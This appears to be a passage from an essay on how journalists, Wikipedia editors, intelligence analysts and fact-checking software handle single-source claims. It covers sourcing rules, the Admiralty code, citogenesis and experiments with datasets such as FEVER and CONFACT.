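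The kind of claim can matter as much as the kind of source. An older in-house BBC guide set a basic rule of two independent sources, but accepted a BBC correspondent alone, or an AP report of a White House statement. The BBC's *Breaking News*, a separate guide for its news website, let editors run some stories from the Press Association, a British news agency, without a second source, but they still had to treat details such as a specific death toll with caution until the BBC had checked them. An editor could thus rely on the agency alone for the fact of a train crash but not for the number of dead. This makes sense if early casualty figures are wrong much more often than early reports that a crash has happened. The American broadcaster PBS also takes the kind of claim into account, generally asking for two authoritative, independent sources on the record before a programme includes breaking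 news or a controversial assertion.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy accepts one reliable source for an ordinary statement but requires several high-quality ones for an exceptional claim. Editors are also supposed to be wary of a surprising or important claim that mainstream sources haven't covered, which is an argument from silence. The policy roughly follows Bayes' rule, since a more surprising claim needs stronger evidence. In 1939, a Wikipedia article following this policy could have said that Smith had announced the coelacanth's survival, but could not have stated the survival as fact.

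PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, sets no minimum number of sources in its checklist. Holan (2022), in *PolitiFact's checklist for thorough fact-checking*, lists seven steps:

1. Ask whoever made the claim for evidence.
2. See whether anyone has fact-checked it before.
3. Search the web, first simply and then with several search engines and different terms.
4. Search specialised databases that ordinary search engines don't reach.
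5. Consult experts with different perspectives.
6. Look in libraries and books.
7. Ask what else there is to check.

The first step exposed *esquivalience* and would have exposed *dord* too, since the publisher had no evidence for it. When no other source mentions a claim, further searching may turn up nothing, but a fact-checker can still ask the original source to show where it got the information.

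### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence analysts often know who supplied a report but have nothing to check it against. NATO members grade such reports with the Admiralty code, which John Godfrey, the director of British naval intelligence, is said to have devised around the time of the Second World War. Each report gets a letter for the source and a digit for the information.

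| Letter | Source | Digit | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

A lone claim can never get a 1, because nobody has confirmed it. If an excellent encyclopedia gives an obscure painter's birth date, and the date fits what we know about the painter's career, the grade is A2. If there is nothing to compare the date with, the grade is A6. Smith's letter would probably have got A5 in 1939, since the journal was excellent but the claim contradicted every textbook. The grade would have become A1 when the second specimen turned up in December 1952.

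Suppose an agency turned the letters A to E into the numbers 1 to 5 and averaged each report's two ratings into a single score. Smith's letter (A5) would score 3, as would a plausible rumour from a mediocre informant (C3) and a known liar's report that several independent witnesses have since confirmed (E1). But an analyst should respond differently to each. Smith's letter calls for an expedition to find another fish, and the rumour calls for a better informant. The liar's report needs nothing more, because the witnesses have made the liar's record irrelevant.

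An average is a crude way to merge the scores. A probability from Bayes' rule would be much better, but it still wouldn't show whether the confidence depends on a single source. In the meteorite example, the survey's report justified 98% confidence in Ashby, and two independent villagers justified 99.6%. These numbers are nearly the same, but if we learn that the survey's clerks have been entering the wrong parish, the first falls sharply while the second doesn't change.

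Analysts using the code are supposed to choose the digit, which rates the information, without regard to the letter, which rates the source, so that a source's reputation doesn't influence how they judge the information. This is awkward for a lone claim, because the source's reputation is most of the evidence. Claims rated A6 and E6 deserve very different degrees of belief despite having the same digit, so whoever uses the report has to consider the letter and digit together.

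### How a Wikipedia sentence can confirm itself

A grade of 1 is only as reliable as the confirmation behind it, and that confirmation can be circular. For example, someone adds an unsourced sentence to Wikipedia, a journalist copies it into an article without attribution, and a Wikipedia editor then cites the article to support the sentence. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this *citogenesis* in 2011.

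In July 2008, Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old American student, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. Breves had made the name up after mistaking some coatis for aardvarks on a trip to Brazil. *The New Yorker* reported in 2014 that the name had spread to hundreds of websites, British newspapers including the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*, and a book from a university press. By then, Wikipedia's article cited a 2010 *Telegraph* article as evidence for the nickname.

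On the Admiralty scale, the claim had risen from about F6 to something close to A1, although no one had found new evidence. The best clue was that a web search found no use of the name from before the edit. A model trained on undated copies of these pages doesn't have that clue. As with *esquivalience*, the copying also made the claim slightly true, because some people now call the coati a Brazilian aardvark.

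*Journalists Citing Wikipedia* (Loose Wire Blog, 2011) quotes a Reuters rule meant to prevent this. Reuters journalists may start their research on Wikipedia, but they must not quote it, copy from it or use it as an attributable source. If they all obeyed, Wikipedia could never end up citing a Reuters story that had copied an error from Wikipedia. But a journalist who breaks the rule has good reason to hide it, so the next editor may not see the credit to Wikipedia that would have warned them not to cite the story.

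### How often fact-checkers agree

In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) examined how often fact-checkers' verdicts agree, using 11,639 articles from Snopes, a website that investigates rumours, and 10,710 from PolitiFact. Software that compared the articles' wording found a PolitiFact match for 749 of the Snopes claims. The two organisations had given the same rating in 521 of these (69.6%), and the researchers went through the other 228 by hand.

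| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "Miscaptioned" and "Satire" | 98 |
| The two articles focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes found the claim unproven, PolitiFact found it false | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The single contradiction was about whether the word "anyone" in a column by the politician Ben Carson meant illegal immigrants or all Americans.

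One contradiction in 749 is a very good result, though the count depends on what qualifies as a contradiction. For example, Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise as false, while PolitiFact rated a similar claim mostly false because the budget for members' offices had gone up. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a difference in focus, but a reader could reasonably call it a mild disagreement. Their paper also cites an earlier study by Lim, which found that PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s fact-checker agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on ambiguous statements.

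The two organisations are not fully independent either. The second step of PolitiFact's checklist is to look for earlier fact-checks, although Holan recommends confirming their sources separately. In April 2021, Snopes rated as unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it false in an article that cited the one from Snopes. PolitiFact clearly hadn't just copied the verdict, but its researchers had the earlier article to draw on.

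For lone claims, I think the more important number is the share of Snopes claims that had no match at PolitiFact, which was about 94%. The software probably missed some pairs with different wording, and other organisations may have checked the same claims. Even so, a reader or a search engine will often be able to find only one fact-check of a claim, which makes the verdict close to a lone claim itself.

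Lee and colleagues compared verdicts and did not count the sources behind them, so their results can't show how often fact-checkers meet the IFCN's standard of more than one source or use its exception. But the 13 claims that Snopes rated unproven show that fact-checkers sometimes decline to give a verdict when the evidence is thin. Most models in the SMeL Test failed to do this.

### Automated fact-checking

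What counts as true for fact-checking software depends on the data researchers use to test it. FEVER, a dataset from 2018, has 185,445 claims that people wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, using only Wikipedia as evidence.

This is a sensible way to test whether a system can find and understand the relevant sentence, but it is a circular test of factual accuracy, because any false sentence in Wikipedia counts as evidence for itself. If the snapshot contained Breves' edit, a system would score a point for confirming that coatis are known as Brazilian aardvarks and lose one for doubting it. The evidence in FEVER comes from the opening sections of articles, and Walden and colleagues found that the rest of the article doesn't always support what the opening says.

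A later dataset, AVeriTeC, uses real claims and evidence from the open web. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as containing 4,568 claims that 50 organisations had fact-checked. Besides "supported" and "refuted", it has labels for claims with too little evidence and for claims with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, so a system can get credit for flagging such claims. Systems are graded against the fact-checkers' verdicts, so if a verdict is wrong, a system that finds better evidence will lose marks.

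Ge and colleagues built a dataset called CONFACT to test how models handle web search results that disagree. They took 3,180 claims with clear verdicts from AVeriTeC and a similar collection, turned each into a yes-or-no question, and saved the first ten web pages that Google returned. GPT-4 judged whether each page supported or refuted the claim, and 611 claims had pages on both sides. One of these claims was that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French national team over comments by President Macron. An Iranian news agency reported this as true, while the BBC reported that Pogba had called the story fake and planned to sue.

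Of the 611 claims, 486 were false and 125 were true. A program that always answered "no" would be right 79.5% of the time, so accuracy alone is a poor measure. Ge and colleagues also report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each of the two answers, "yes" and "no", and then averages the two results. The same program would get an F1 score of about 44%.

They also tried having the model answer from each passage separately and then taking a majority vote. This gave an accuracy of almost 80% and an F1 score of about 46% with all three models they tested. We can calculate from those scores that majority voting recognised only 2 of the 125 true claims. When Llama 3.1 instead read all the passages together and answered directly, it recognised about 98 of the true claims, but it also got about 148 of the 486 false claims wrong.

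A likely reason for the failure of voting is that many passages on a web page don't settle the question, and the model answers "no" when it reads them. If so, voting counts inconclusive passages as evidence against the claim. It also counts three copies of a story as three votes.

Ge and colleagues then gave the models information about the sources. They took it from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. In some tests, a language model wrote a description of any outlet the website did not cover. The table shows F1 scores for two of the models.

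| Method | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no information about sources | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| Direct answer, with the website's ratings | 68.0% | 73.1% |
| Direct answer, with ratings and written descriptions | 69.3% | 73.5% |
| Reasoning first, no information about sources | 68.5% | 71.5% |
| Reasoning first, with the website's ratings | 68.3% | 73.9% |
| Removing pages from outlets with low ratings | 66.3% | 71.0% |
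| Ranking passages partly by credibility | 62.8% | 67.8% |

The ratings added only two or three points when the models answered directly. Llama gained about as much from reasoning before it answered, and when it reasoned first, the ratings added nothing. Not knowing who published a page can't be the models' only problem, since they usually had the outlet's reputation and still made many mistakes.

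Ranking passages by credibility made the results worse. In that method, each passage gets a score:

score = relevance + β × credibility

The number β sets how much credibility counts, and the model reads only the passages with the highest scores. Each score merges two different qualities into one number, as in the Admiralty example. A passage from a respected newspaper that hardly touches on the claim can displace one from an obscure site that settles it. Ge and colleagues suggest this explanation, and add that reducing a detailed description of an outlet to one number loses information. The models did best when they received the passage and the description together and could weigh them for each question.

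People don't necessarily do better with the same information. Four language-technology researchers each answered questions about ten CONFACT claims under three conditions. They were right 49.5% of the time with no information about sources, 50.3% with the website's ratings, and 48.5% with ratings and machine-written descriptions. They often answered "unsure". The sample is far too small to compare the three conditions, but the results suggest these questions are hard.

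CONFACT covers only disputed claims, and none of its methods counts independent sources. To count them, a system would first have to group pages that share an origin. The detectors that Metales and colleagues tried often failed to do this for real news articles, so the count would often be too high.

### What a model would need to follow these rules

Attribution is the easiest rule for a model to follow. A system that has just retrieved a page has its address and could name the page in the sentence that states the claim, as AP reporters must, though a model that answers from its weights usually can't. The Reuters rule against writing "sources" when there is only one is harder to follow, because a model would have to identify which pages copied from others. Publication dates would help a great deal with that.

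To apply the test of direct knowledge, a model needs to know how the source learned the fact. Sometimes the text makes this clear, as when a scientist describes a specimen, and a model could learn to look for such signs. To apply the BBC's caution about death tolls, it would need to know roughly how often a given source gets a given kind of detail wrong. An ordinary chatbot can't take PolitiFact's first step because it can't phone an editor, but an agent with an email account could write to one.

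The models in these experiments mostly behaved in ways that the newsroom rules forbid. In Kumar and Chopra's tests, for example, most models often gave up correct answers when an unnamed "verified source" contradicted them. Reuters' 2011 handbook bans similarly vague descriptions, such as "reliable sources", because its journalists shouldn't be quoting unreliable sources in the first place.
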